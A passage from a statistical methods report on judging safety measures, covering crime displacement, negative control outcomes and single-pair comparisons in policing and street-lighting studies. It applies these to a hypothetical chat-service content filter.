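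The 90 per cent interval for the total includes zero, so the results do not show that the patrols increased crime. They do make a large overall reduction unlikely. The 2019 paper rules out a fall of more than 2 to 3 per cent, and the later journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), puts the limit at 2 per cent. But 2 per cent of the city's reported crime is about 800 crimes, and the measures seem to have prevented only about 100 on the treated streets. Even with 1,919 streets, the trial was too imprecise to show whether those crimes had moved elsewhere.

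Displacement differed by type of crime. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, and violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief has a lasting motive and goes elsewhere, while someone stopped from acting violently in a moment of anger may not do so later.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga and colleagues, 2019), a review of 65 studies, makes two main criticisms of the trial's measurements. The first is that treated and untreated streets were often next to each other, so the patrols probably affected the control streets. The sorting by distance was meant to deal with this, but it works only if displacement fades within a few hundred metres. The second is that the trial's categories mixed robbery with property crime and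 left out burglary and theft from the person. This problem bears directly on the contrast between property and violent crime, and sorting by distance does not fix it.

Blattman and colleagues criticize the earlier hot-spots studies for being small, with a median of fewer than 30 places in each group. Of the nine studies with more than 15 control places, six found diffusion and three found displacement. Blattman and colleagues argue that the earlier studies, even combined, are still compatible with large displacement. They also cite a trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in India, where drunk drivers took other roads because they still had to get home and could easily change routes.

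### Where the users of an online service go

Distance matters little online, so an evaluator cannot define an area around a service in which to look for displaced harm. The harm could move anywhere else the service's users can reach, and the best evidence comes from following those users.

On 4 October 2021, Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, used minute-by-minute tracking data from panels of people in the United States and Spain to see how they spent the time instead. Other social media and messaging services gained the most, but people also turned to streaming, voice and video calls, and news, with differences between the countries. For a substantial share of the time, especially in the United States, people put their devices down instead of using another service.

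These are ordinary uses, not harm, but the two chat services pose a closely similar problem. Comparing Facebook with a single rival would have missed much of the shift, because activity moved between different kinds of service. Assuming that all the lost activity went elsewhere would also have been wrong.

Nearly all of the switching came from people who already used other services. They switched at roughly ten times the rate of everyone else. In an invented example, a filter blocks requests from 1,000 users of service A, of whom 300 also use service B. If 20 per cent of those 300 take their requests to B and 2 per cent of the other 700 do, 60 of the 74 people who move already used B. An evaluator who knows how many of A's users already have accounts elsewhere can anticipate much of the displacement before the filter starts.

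Unlike a filter, which blocks only some requests, the outage stopped everyone from using the services at the same time, so people looking for their friends could find them on the alternatives. The people whose requests a filter blocks may also be unusually determined. The outage lasted only six hours, which left little time to discover and learn a new service, so a permanent measure might move more people to alternatives they had never used.

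Some of the change also lasted beyond the outage. The heaviest users of Meta's services spent a smaller share of their time on them in the following four weeks. Displaced users may therefore not return when a safety measure is switched off, as the Kansas City patrols were in 1993. Harm at A could stay low after the filter is removed, even though much of it now happens at B.

### Choosing destinations and controls

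*Assessing Displacement* gives three criteria for choosing where to look for displaced harm. There should be a specific reason to expect harm to move there, no other measure should affect the place at the same time, and the place should not be much larger or smaller than the treated area. The seven beats in Kansas City were too large, with 4.5 times as many gun crimes as beat 144. Displacement would have been easier to detect in a smaller ring around beat 144, or at the corners where gun carriers were likely to go, though a ring that is too small misses harm that moves further away.

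When a chat service blocks requests, the most important places to look for displaced harm are the other services its users already have accounts with, followed by those that answer the blocked requests most readily. Some users can also run a model on their own computer, where no company counts the outputs. The evaluator should also check for displacement within service A, to other languages or wordings and to later months. If harm moves to places that nobody measures, adding up the changes in the measured places overstates the net gain.

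*Assessing Displacement* recommends a control that resembles the treated area but that the measure could not possibly influence. Online, these two requirements conflict. The service most like A in its users, languages and abilities is the best match, but it is also the most likely place for A's users to go. Careful matching can therefore increase the error from displacement. Beat 242 had some protection because it lay several miles from beat 144, but anyone with a browser can reach one chat service as easily as another.

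One control cannot measure both the trend and displacement, because the change at B is the sum of the two:

change at B = market trend + harm displaced from A

The change at the control service, B, combines the background trend with any harm displaced from the treated service, A, so the evaluator cannot separate the two from that change alone. A third service, C, which A's users would not turn to, shows the trend alone, and subtracting it from the change at B gives the displaced harm. The evaluator can also compare the combined total for A and B with the trend at C, because harm that moves from A to B leaves that total unchanged.

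Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, recommend a separate control for the destination as well. They avoid the quotient because its denominators can be zero or close to it, which leaves it without a usable standard error. Their alternative uses subtraction:

(change in treated area − change in its control) + (change in destination − change in its control)

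In their example, crime fell by 10 in the treated area and by 5 in its control. It rose by 2 in the destination and by 1 in its control. The result is (−10 + 5) + (2 − 1) = −4, or four fewer crimes overall. For independent events, the variance is again the sum of the counts, and there are now eight of them.

The extra units make the estimate less biased but also less precise. If each count has an independent shock with a standard deviation of 13 harmful outputs, the comparison of A with B has a standard deviation of 26 from the shocks alone. The estimate of the net effect on A and B has a standard deviation of 37 if each has its own control, and 45 if both share service C, because C's shocks then count twice. When incidents are rare, the estimate can be too imprecise to detect even a measure that prevents all of them. If all four areas average five incidents in each period, Wheeler and Ratcliffe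 calculate a standard error of 6.3, so the net reduction would have to exceed 12 to be significant, but the treated area had only about five incidents to prevent.

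## What unchanged outcomes can and cannot show

People who defend a safety measure often add that nothing else changed. Suppose that harmful outputs at chat service A fell from 140 to 84, while its users reported 200 cases of harassment by other users in both the quarter before the filter and the quarter after. Service B also had 200 in each quarter, so the ratio of ratios for harassment is 1. The company could use this to argue that no outside shock caused the fall in harmful outputs, because a shock would have changed harassment too. It could also argue that the filter had no side effects on how users treat one another, or that the filter worked by blocking answers rather than driving abusive users away, since harassment would have fallen if they had left.

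An unchanged harassment count can't by itself rule out both a shock and a side effect of the filter, because ruling out either one requires knowing that the other did not affect the count. To rule out a shock, the evaluator has to know that the filter could not affect harassment and that the shock would have noticeably reduced it. If the people who left only ever talked to the model, for example, their leaving would not change the count. To rule out side effects, the evaluator has to know that no shock was hiding one. If the filter raised harassment by 20 per cent in a quarter when A lost a sixth of its users for unrelated reasons, the count would stay at 200.

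### Conditions for a negative control outcome

A *negative control outcome* is an outcome that an evaluator uses to look for outside shocks. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) took the idea from laboratory scientists, who may repeat an experiment without its key ingredient to check that nothing else produces the result. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the two conditions that a negative control outcome must meet. The measure must not affect it, directly or indirectly, and whatever could bias the estimate for the main outcome must also bias the estimate for the negative control.

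Evaluators in psychology and education call much the same thing a *nonequivalent dependent variable*, a term from the work of Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell in the 1970s. It is a second outcome that should respond to the same outside influences as the main one but not to the safety measure. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) include it among the features an evaluator can add to a series of measurements over time. *Using nonequivalent dependent variables to reduce internal validity threats in quasi-experiments* (Coryn and Hobson, 2011) traces its history and gives examples.

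For two units, the conditions take a simple form. Let u be a shock that hits service A but not B, and measure changes in logarithms so that effects add up:

estimate for harmful outputs = f + a × u
estimate for harassment = g + b × u

The filter changes harmful outputs by f and harassment by g, and a and b are how strongly the shock moves each. The first condition is that g = 0, and the second is that b is about as large as a. If both hold, an estimate of zero for harassment means there was no shock, so the whole estimate for harmful outputs is the filter's effect. But if b is zero, harassment stays flat however large the shock is.

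An unchanged outcome is evidence only against shocks that would have changed it. If A had lost many users, or if its reviewers had become more lenient about everything, both counts would probably have fallen. The unchanged harassment count is evidence against these explanations, but it doesn't make it any less likely that the model was retrained, or that a trick for extracting dangerous answers stopped working in the second quarter, because neither would affect how users treat one another.

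Harmful outputs in a language the filter does not cover would be a better negative control, since retraining would probably reduce them too. But some users might switch to that language to avoid the filter, which would break the first condition. This conflict is common because an outcome that more closely resembles the main one shares more of its shocks, but the measure is also more likely to affect it.

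Two shocks can also cancel out in the negative control but not in the main outcome. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, warn of this and of the opposite error, in which the negative control changes although the main estimate is sound. For example, a new button for reporting harassment could raise the number of reports without affecting harmful outputs.

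Researchers seldom explain why they expect both outcomes to share the same bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3 per cent gave a reason, and 43.5 per cent did not specify which type of bias the controls were meant to detect.

Martijn Schuemie and colleagues developed another approach for drug safety studies, which uses dozens of negative controls. The spread of the estimates for these controls shows how large an error can arise when there is no effect. This could supply some of the information about unit-level shocks that four counts lack. Suppose A and B record 30 kinds of event that the filter cannot affect, and the logarithms of the 30 ratios of ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, after allowing for the randomness of individual events. The p-value for the fall in harmful outputs is about 0.001 if those outputs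 are independent events, but including the extra scatter raises it to 0.06. The correction assumes that the errors in the 30 estimates are typical of the error in the main one. Bots and colleagues warn that if they are not, the corrected p-value is no more reliable than the original.

### How much an unchanged count excludes

Even with 200 reports of harassment in each of the four cells, a ratio of exactly 1 is not firm evidence of no effect. If the reports are independent events, the variance of the ratio's logarithm is 4/200 = 0.02, so the standard error is 0.14 and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.32. The counts are compatible with a relative fall of 24 per cent and with a rise of 32 per cent. With an overdispersion factor of 3.6, the interval widens to 0.59–1.69.

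An *equivalence test* can show that any change is smaller than a stated margin, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find a change. In the usual version, the evaluator chooses the smallest fall and the smallest rise that would matter, and runs one test against each. If both tests reject a change that large at the 5 per cent level, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between the two limits.

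If the margin runs from 0.80 to 1.25, the test fails for harassment even though the observed ratio is exactly 1, because the 90 per cent interval is 0.79 to 1.26. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing when nothing has changed, the evaluator would need about 690 independent reports in each cell.

The right margin depends on what the unchanged outcome is meant to show. Suppose the company wants to rule out a shock, and would keep the filter if it cut harmful outputs by at least 20 per cent, a ratio of 0.80. The estimated ratio is 0.56, or 0.80 × 0.70, so a shock would have to reduce harmful outputs by 30 per cent to leave the filter with an effect of only 20 per cent. If that shock would reduce harassment equally, the margin is 0.70. The lower end of the 90 per cent interval for harassment is 0.79, so the data exclude a shock of that size (taking the 0.56 as exact). If harassment responds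 only half as strongly, the same shock would lower its ratio to 0.84, which the data don't exclude.

For side effects, the margin is the smallest rise in harassment that would outweigh the filter's benefits. If that is 10 per cent, the margin is a ratio of 1.10, and the interval extends well beyond it. The same 800 reports can therefore rule out a large shock but not a harmful side effect. For the mechanism, the margin is the change that the rival explanation predicts. If the people who might have left A caused a tenth of its harassment, their departure would give a ratio of 0.90, which these data cannot distinguish from 1.

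Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always choose one wide enough to produce a null result.

### Gun crime and total violence in Kansas City

Sherman and colleagues concluded that the Kansas City patrols affected only gun crime, partly because total violent offences did not change in beat 144. But most gun crimes are violent offences and count towards that total. If gun crime fell by half and other violence stayed level, total violence must have fallen too. An unchanged total would mean that other violence had risen, which would count against their conclusion.

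The total should have fallen by a large amount. In the breakdown by Sherman and colleagues, 95 per cent of the beat's gun crimes were homicides, rapes, armed robberies or aggravated assaults. At that rate, the drop of 83 gun crimes included about 79 violent ones.

The beat had 349 violent felonies in 1991. Gun crime was much higher just before the patrols, so 1991 is not the right baseline, but it gives a rough figure for violence without guns. About 174 of that year's 183 gun crimes would have been violent, which leaves 175 violent felonies without guns, or 98 per 29 weeks. If that number stayed the same, total violent felonies would have fallen from about 258 before the patrols to 179 during them, a drop of 31 per cent.

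Perhaps people switched to other weapons. Violent felonies without guns would then have risen by 81 per cent, from about 98 to 177. Such displacement could still save lives if the other weapons were less deadly.

A change in recording could have had the same effect on the figures. If officers had mentioned guns less often in their reports, recorded gun crime would have fallen without changing the total. But they would have had to leave the gun out of about half the relevant reports, and nothing in the study suggests that they did. Drive-by shootings also fell, and a separate police unit identified those by reviewing incident reports.

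Alternatively, the total may have fallen without the tests detecting it. If the offences are independent events, a drop from 258 to 179 is 3.8 standard errors, and a test would almost certainly detect it. The drop would stop being significant if the variance were about 3.7 times what independence implies. However, the researchers' "violent offenses" may have included minor assaults as well as felonies. If the minor assaults doubled the total, a test would miss a fall of 79 more than a quarter of the time, even with independent events. The same fall would be harder still to detect among all reported offences or all calls to the police.

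It seems most likely that the total fell but the fall went undetected, because the other explanations require either a near doubling of other violence or a drastic change in how officers wrote reports. An undetected fall also fits Shaw's finding that total serious crime in the beat began to drop in June 1992. If the total did fall, the patrols may still have affected only gun crime, but the supposedly unchanged total is not evidence that they did.

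Three kinds of data would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Violent offences recorded without guns | Residents' reports of shots fired | Gunshot wounds treated in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other weapons replaced guns | Rise | Fall | Fall |
| Officers recorded fewer guns | Rise | No change | No change |
| Total violence fell, but the tests missed it | No change | Fall | Fall |

Sherman and colleagues report 86 shots-fired incidents in beat 144 and 120 in beat 242 in 1991, but they do not report the numbers during the patrols.

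Property crime is a better negative control than total violence because it hardly overlaps with gun crime. Like total violence, it did not change, which is evidence against broad shocks such as residents moving away or reporting fewer crimes. But property crime would also have stayed the same if shootings had fallen because two gangs ended a feud in July 1992.

Unchanged property crime is also weak evidence that the patrols worked specifically through their effect on guns. If the sight of police cars deterred offenders in general, property crime should have fallen too. But the two cars together spent only about three hours a night patrolling the beat, so any fall might have been too small to notice.

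### Daytime crime in street-lighting studies

In several studies of street lighting, daytime crime fell after the new lights went up, even though the lights are off during the day. Daytime crime may therefore not be the ideal negative control it appears to be, despite happening in the same streets, with the same residents and police and probably many of the same offenders.

Stephen Atkins and colleagues used daytime crime as the control in a 1991 Home Office study of new lighting in Wandsworth, a London borough. Pease reanalysed their figures in *A Review of Street Lighting Evaluations*. In the relit zones, recorded crime fell from 7,480 in the year before the new lights to 6,399 in the year after. It fell 17 per cent in darkness and 11 per cent in daylight, so the ratio of ratios is 0.83 ÷ 0.89 = 0.93. Atkins and colleagues found no significant effect overall.

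Pease objects that the lights may have caused the daytime fall too. Crime across London was rising by about 0.5 per cent a year, and if that is the right comparison, the lights may have caused the whole fall of 14 per cent. He also reports that crime fell significantly more in darkness than in daylight, with a p-value below 0.001. A calculation from the published total and percentages gives a p-value of about 0.04 even if crimes are independent events, and slight overdispersion would make the difference non-significant.

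Pease lists six ways a street light could prevent crime even when it is off, including the presence of workers during installation, new lamp posts that suggest to offenders that someone looks after the area, and greater pride among residents. Police may also arrest someone at night who would otherwise have offended by day. *Street Lighting and Crime*, Painter and Farrington's study of relighting in Stoke-on-Trent, combines two mechanisms. Better visibility reduces crime after dark, and community pride leads residents to watch the area more closely, which reduces crime at all hours.

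If this is right, daytime crime fails the first condition for a negative control. Suppose that lighting multiplies night-time crime by n and daytime crime by d, while outside influences multiply both by s. Dividing the change at night by the change by day gives

(n × s) ÷ (d × s) = n ÷ d

The outside influences cancel out, but so does any effect that lighting has at all hours.

In Painter and Farrington's earlier study in Dudley, the estimated effect of the lights depends on the comparison used. Crime fell by 41 per cent on the relit estate and by 15 per cent on the comparison estate, a ratio of ratios of 0.69, which implies that the lights reduced crime by 31 per cent. But about 70 per cent of crimes happened after dark on both estates, before and after the change, so daytime crime fell about as much as night-time crime. If daytime crime is used as the control instead, the estimated effect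 is about zero.

The share of crimes after dark also stayed at about 70 per cent in the relit part of Stoke, while in the control area it rose from 49 to 63 per cent. Painter and Farrington infer that, relative to the control area, lighting reduced crime more at night than during the day. They describe the rise as statistically significant, but the control households reported only about 60 crimes in each survey.

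Their evidence for community pride comes from residents' opinions. The proportion who thought their area well kept rose from 39 to 57 per cent in the area with new lights, and fell from 47 to 37 per cent in the control area. The theory predicts this, though residents may also think better of an area because crime has fallen there for some other reason.

If the theory is right, crime should fall at least as much after dark as by day, because both mechanisms, visibility and pride, operate at night. A larger fall by day would therefore count against it. A sceptic could still complain that the theory fits too many results, since visibility would explain a fall only at night and pride would explain a fall by day as well.

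Marchant and Norman point to a pattern that fits this prediction poorly. In a 2022 review by Welsh and colleagues, the studies that counted crime at all hours show a highly significant fall when combined, but the studies that counted only night-time crime do not. However, the two groups of studies cover different places, and the lack of a significant fall at night does not show that night-time crime did not fall.

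Atkins and colleagues also compared offences they thought lighting was likely to affect, which fell by 3 per cent, with those they thought it was unlikely to affect, which fell by 24 per cent. Using the "unlikely" crimes as the negative control gives a ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.76 = 1.28, as though lighting had increased the "likely" crimes by 28 per cent. Painter and Farrington call the classification dubious because it put robbery and violence among the "unlikely" crimes, although both had fallen significantly in an earlier American lighting project. The two groups of crimes could also have had different trends regardless of the lighting.

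In their study of new street lights in Leeds, Marchant and Norman used the ratio of crimes in darkness to crimes in daylight as their main outcome, to remove influences that affect crime at all hours. They could tell whether it was dark for only 471,374 of the 679,452 recorded crimes. They also analysed crimes in darkness without comparing them to daylight crimes, and crimes at all hours, which would include any benefit from community pride. All three estimates were close to zero, so the conclusion for Leeds does not depend on whether new lights also reduce daytime crime.

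## How single-pair findings fared in larger studies and randomised trials

The council that paid for the new lamps in Leeds had expected crime to fall. When it applied to the UK government for funding in 2004, it cited "two rigorous studies at Dudley and Stoke-on-Trent" in its business case. Both studies had estimated the effect of new lighting mainly by comparing one relit area with one control area. The council wrote that research suggested crime reductions of over 25 per cent, but it assumed a more cautious 20 per cent reduction, in night-time crime only. According to Marchant and Norman, it valued the crime the lamps would prevent at £109 million.

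### Thirteen pairs combined

The forecast was in line with a wider set of studies. In their 2002 review, Farrington and Welsh combined 13 single pairs, including Dudley and Stoke, into one estimate of 1.25 (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 1.32). Their ratio has the control area in the numerator, so a value above 1 favours lighting. Marchant repeated the calculation from the published counts and got 1.22 (interval 1.15 to 1.29). With the treated area in the numerator, as in the ratios below, the two results are 0.80 and 0.82.

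The 13 results ranged from 0.26 in a covered market in Birmingham to 1.33 in Indianapolis. Pooling gives more weight to studies with more crimes, so Bristol (0.74) and New Orleans (1.02) together accounted for 61 per cent of it. The narrow interval around the average does not reflect how much more the 13 results differ than chance would explain.

Welsh and Farrington allowed for this in 2008 with a random-effects model, in which the true effect can vary from place to place. The average was 0.79, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.92. That interval is for the average over many places, but a council needs to know what will happen in one. A new calculation from Marchant's figures gives a range of about 0.48 to 1.30 for the effect in one further place. A fall of 20 per cent was a reasonable best guess, but the same 13 studies were compatible with crime halving or rising by 30 per cent. Some of the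 spread probably comes from unit-level shocks rather than real differences in the effect of lighting. If so, the true effect varies less than this range implies, and each single study is a worse guide to it than its own interval suggests.

Results also differed by country. Crime fell by 38 per cent relative to the control areas in the five British studies, but by a non-significant 7 per cent in the eight American ones. All but one of the American studies date from the 1970s. The British studies were more likely to have been published, so Welsh and Farrington could not tell whether the countries really differed or whether favourable results were more likely to be published.

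#### How much the analyst's choices matter

To reduce each study to four counts, the reviewers had to choose the periods and the control area. They later tried some alternatives.

| Study | Choice in the review | Alternative | Ratio of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol | First 12 months of data as the baseline | All 18 months before the relighting | 0.74 becomes 0.81 |
| Birmingham | Baseline from 1982 and 1983 | Baseline from 1983 only | 0.26 becomes 0.46 |
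| Stoke-on-Trent | Adjoining area left out | Adjoining area added to the control | 0.58 becomes 0.90 |

With all three changes and two studies the reviewers had originally excluded, the pooled ratio was 0.86 (interval 0.78 to 0.95). The average was much less sensitive to these changes than the individual results were.

The effect in Stoke nearly disappears because crime fell by 43 per cent in the relit area and by 45 per cent in the adjoining area, which kept its old lamps. It fell by only 2 per cent in the control area. Welsh and Farrington interpret the fall in the adjoining area as a diffusion of benefits, and give this as their reason for excluding it from the control. If crime was falling in that part of the city anyway, the figures would suggest that the new lamps did almost nothing.

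Bristol replaced the lamps gradually over 28 months, and the police figures cover nine successive half-years. The review compared an early year with the last one and ignored the time between. Henry Shaftoe, who carried out the original study, had found no association between the new lighting and night-time crime. Farrington and Welsh then fitted a regression to the series and found a significant reduction. Marchant and Norman object that the result loses significance without the term for changes common to both areas, which was not itself significant. That is a poor reason to remove the term, because a difference-in-differences needs it regardless. Still, the Bristol study, which has the most weight in the review, supports either conclusion depending on the analysis.

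### The relighting of Leeds

Between January 2005 and September 2013, contractors in Leeds installed 78,189 white lamps, mostly in place of orange ones. Marchant and Norman divided the city into 107 areas with 5,000 to 15,000 residents each, and counted each area's crimes in each of 456 weeks. Because the work began at different times and went at different speeds across the city, they could compare areas where most of the lamps were new with areas where few were in any given week, and compare each area with its own past. They fitted a separate curve to the underlying trend in each area and allowed for the time of year and public holidays.

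This design avoids several of the problems of a single pair. A burglar's arrest in one area has little effect on an estimate based on 107 areas. The contractors also worked outwards from two depots in whatever order suited them, without regard to crime. They did not pick areas because of a year of high crime, so regression to the mean should not have made the lamps look more effective than they were.

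With relighting, night-time crime rose by an estimated 2 per cent relative to daytime crime (interval from a fall of 3 per cent to a rise of 7). The estimated rise was 3 per cent without the adjustment for daytime crime (from a fall of 1 to a rise of 8), and also 3 per cent for crime at all hours (0 to 6). The council had assumed a fall of 20 per cent, which is far outside these intervals. Crime was falling throughout Leeds and nationally in those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison might well have seemed to confirm the council's forecast.

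The estimate depends somewhat on the curve used to model the underlying trend. With a slightly simpler curve, relighting was associated with a statistically significant rise in crime of about 5 per cent. Marchant and Norman prefer the more flexible curve because it fits better. Simpler curves generally gave larger rises, and none of the versions gave a fall. Displacement is unlikely to have hidden a benefit, because crime moving from relit areas to areas still waiting would have made relighting look more effective than it was. A diffusion of benefits, in which relighting also reduced crime in the waiting areas, could have hidden a benefit.

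Both sides in this dispute have interests in the outcome. One of the two Leeds researchers is concerned about the effect of light pollution on astronomy and wildlife, and the other about waste of public money. They sent their analysis plan to three outside researchers before they started, and published their data. A lighting company funded the research in Dudley and Stoke, and Farrington co-wrote both those studies and the reviews that combined them with others.

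A second large British study, from the LANTERNS project, was less precise. Rebecca Steinbach, Chloe Perkins and colleagues analysed crime in 62 local authorities in England and Wales from December 2010 to December 2013 and estimated a ratio of 0.89 for a change to white light, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.03. This range includes both the 20 per cent fall hoped for in Leeds and the 3 per cent rise recorded there.

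The LANTERNS researchers saw weak evidence that white light reduces crime, and similar evidence for dimming the lamps (ratio 0.84, interval 0.70 to 1.02). Marchant and Norman find it odd that better and worse visibility should both reduce crime, which is a fair reason to suspect noise. They also call the LANTERNS result consistent with their own, but this somewhat overstates the agreement, because their test of the difference between the two results gives a p-value of 0.06.

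### A randomised trial in New York

In 2016, Aaron Chalfin and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of outdoor lighting and crime. From 340 public housing developments, the New York police named 80 that had high crime and seemed to need more light. The researchers paired these developments by size and past outdoor crime at night, then used a lottery to decide which one in each pair would get temporary light towers. A second lottery decided how many towers each of the 40 chosen developments received, with a minimum of two and an average of about seven.

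The researchers estimated that serious crime outdoors at night fell by 36 per cent over the first six months, after allowing for crime that might have moved to nearby streets. According to *Bright Lights, Fewer Serious Crimes in New York City Projects*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, only about 11 per cent of the crimes considered happen outdoors at night, so the fall amounts to about 4 per cent of all serious crime in the developments.

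The city had planned to remove the towers after six months but kept them because residents liked them. In *Can Deterrence Persist?*, Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues (2022) analysed three years of data and estimated that serious outdoor crime fell by 45 per cent at night and by 39 per cent during the day, when the towers were off.

#### Two estimates from one trial

These large figures come from a model of only the developments that got towers, which relates the number of crimes to the number of towers per square foot. The second lottery set that number, so the comparison is still randomised. When Mitre-Becerril and colleagues simply compared developments that got towers with those that did not, they estimated a fall of about 10 per cent with a standard error of 10. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of roughly 30 per cent to a rise of 10.

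They argue that the simple comparison understates what lighting can do, because some developments received too few towers to make a difference. They may be right, but the simple comparison estimates the effect of the programme as a whole, which is what a city would want to know. The larger estimate also relies on extrapolation. The model uses the logarithm of the number of towers per square foot, which is undefined at zero, so it can compare many towers with few but has to extrapolate to compare some with none.

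A check on the control developments supports the model. The lottery had also assigned each of them a number of towers, which they never received. If developments assigned more towers had happened to be improving anyway, crime should also have fallen more in the controls assigned more towers, but the researchers saw little sign of this.

Marchant and Norman consider the trial exploratory, meaning that it can suggest an effect but not confirm one. The trial's researchers did not publish a plan in advance, and they chose which of many background variables to adjust for, at first by hand and later with an automated method. Marchant and Norman also say that the later reports do not mention overdispersion, and that it is unclear how the control group enters the final estimate.

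The follow-up answers some of these criticisms. It uses bootstrapped standard errors, which come from resampling the data and do not require the variance to equal the mean, and its description of the model explains why the controls seem to be missing. The lack of a published plan is harder to dismiss, because one reasonable analysis gives 10 per cent and another gives 45 per cent. The counts are also small, averaging 3.3 serious outdoor crimes at night per development over six months.

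### Why the lighting results differ

| Study | Treatment | Outcome | Estimated change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 pairs, 2008 review | Lighting 2 to 7 times brighter, where known | Mostly all crime or night-time crime | −21% (−32 to −8) |
| Leeds, 107 areas | White lamps in place of mostly orange ones | Night-time crime relative to daytime | +2% (−3 to +7) |
| LANTERNS, 62 authorities | Change to white light | Four types of crime at all hours | −11% (−23 to +3) |
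| New York, treated against control | Light towers added to existing lamps | Serious outdoor crime at night | −10% (about −30 to +10) |
| New York, by number of towers | Same | Same | −45% over three years |

The treatment in New York was very different from the one in Leeds. Each tower gives about 600,000 lumens of light, while a standard street light gives 5,000 to 35,000. Seven towers add as much light as about 120 of the brightest of these street lights, on a site of about 6.5 hectares that already had lamps.

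The towers were also tall and conspicuous, their diesel engines made some noise and smell, and city workers came every day to refuel them. Mitre-Becerril and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the towers as a sign that the police or other officials cared about the place, which would help to explain why crime also fell by day. If so, part of the effect did not come from light, and ordinary lamps would not reproduce that part.

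The two studies also measure different outcomes. If new lamps prevent only serious crime outdoors, a measure that includes shoplifting and fraud will fall by a much smaller percentage. The 36 per cent fall in New York's main outcome is equivalent to a fall of about 4 per cent in serious crime at all hours and places. The Leeds interval for all hours just about excludes even a 4 per cent fall, so the different outcomes do not fully explain the disagreement. But they make it much smaller than a comparison of −36 with +2 suggests.

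The places also differed. The New York police nominated developments with high crime and, in their view, too little light, while Leeds relit almost every street. A measure that works where it is most needed can have little average effect across a city.

For the same reasons, the Leeds results do not prove that the studies in Dudley and Stoke were wrong about their own housing estates, where the new lights were two and five times as bright as the old. They show that the council could not rely on those studies to predict what would happen in Leeds. A forecast from a single pair might fail because the estimate was wrong, or because the estimate was correct but came from a different kind of lighting in a different kind of place, and the four counts from Dudley are not enough to determine which.

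### Gun patrols after Kansas City

Repeats of the Kansas City patrols gave mixed results. In Indianapolis, one of the cities in Koper and Mayo-Wilson's review, police tried gun patrols in two areas in 1997. Gun crime fell by 29 per cent in one area and rose in the other. An evaluator who studied only one area would have reached a clear conclusion without knowing how much it depended on the choice of area. In Pittsburgh, reports of shots fired and gunshot injuries both fell in the patrolled parts of the city relative to the rest.

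A later police-led programme in St. Louis aimed to reduce gun crime and serious violence in one neighbourhood, Wells Goodfellow, which was compared with seven matched controls. CrimeSolutions reports that the programme had no statistically significant effect on gun violence or total violence relative to the controls' average trend. It rates the programme "Ineffective", which is a stronger word than the result supports. With seven controls, a shock to one of them matters less, but a shock to Wells Goodfellow itself could still have hidden a real reduction. The programme was also not an exact repeat of the Kansas City patrols.

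CrimeSolutions rates the Kansas City patrols as effective at reducing drive-by shootings and homicides, but considers the evidence on gun crime inconclusive. Before it began to rate outcomes separately, it rated the programme as a whole "Promising". The two outcomes with the best rating are also the rarest. Police recorded 631 gun crimes in the two beats over the main study period, but only 26 drive-by shootings, and the beats had only 19 homicides in all of 1991.

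CrimeSolutions describes the differences for both rare outcomes as statistically significant, but the test uses only six half-yearly totals and assumes they are independent. Someone who sees only the ratings would probably think the patrols' effect on homicide was better established than their effect on gun crime, although there is far less data on homicide.

### Different methods on the same data

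If two methods give different results for the same site, the methods must be the cause, whereas lighting studies in different cities can disagree because the cities differ. In *Things can only get better*, Hope gives an example from the Reducing Burglary Initiative, a programme of local projects that the British Home Office funded around 2000. Hope led one of the three academic groups that evaluated the projects, and his group used a time-series model to separate each project's effect from the general trend in its area. The Home Office's own published analysis compared the change in each project area with the change in the rest of the police district. The third row of the table was calculated for this report from the first two.

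| Burglary | Project A3 | Project C7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the project area | −47% | +14% |
| Change in the rest of the police district | −25% | +5% |
| Change relative to the rest of the district | −29% | +9% |
| Effect of the project in Hope's model | −37% | +39% |

By both methods, project A3 appears to have reduced burglary by a fairly similar amount. The estimates for C7 lead to very different conclusions. A relative rise of 9 per cent could easily be chance, and an official might reasonably continue the project, but a rise of 39 per cent would mean that it did serious harm. Hope found this embarrassing for the Home Office because C7 used a strategy it endorsed, fitting stronger locks and similar protection to homes to prevent repeat burglaries.

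Hope is a party to the dispute and prefers his own model. The projects were not randomly assigned, so there is no independent result to show which method was more accurate. The example does show how much an estimate for one site can depend on how the evaluator constructs the counterfactual.

#### Which results get published

Hope reports that, of the projects his group studied, the Home Office wrote up only A3 as an example of good practice and never commented publicly on C7. He presumes it chose A3 because burglary had fallen most there, although his model credited two other projects with larger effects. He explains this using the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1969 description of "trapped administrators", politicians who have promised success before the evidence is in. Campbell ironically advised them to pick the worst unit in its worst year, because it could then only improve.

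Selection of this kind makes published single-pair results too large on average, even if every calculation is correct. For the two chat services with shocks of 10 per cent a quarter, the logarithm of the ratio of ratios has a standard error of 0.27, so a fall has to reach 41 per cent to be statistically significant. If the filter prevents 10 per cent of harmful outputs and companies publish only significant falls, every published result will exaggerate the effect at least fourfold. Larger studies would then find smaller effects even if the filter worked equally well everywhere. Selection by significance can't fully explain the street lighting results, because the pooled estimate includes seven studies with no significant fall.

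#### A check against randomised trials

Randomised trials provide a better standard of comparison. Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, took trials that had randomised whole clinics, hospitals or care homes. They dropped the control group and analysed the treated group alone as an *interrupted time series*. They fitted one line to the results before the change and another to the results after it, then measured the gap between the two lines halfway through the later period. They compared this gap with the result of the full trial.

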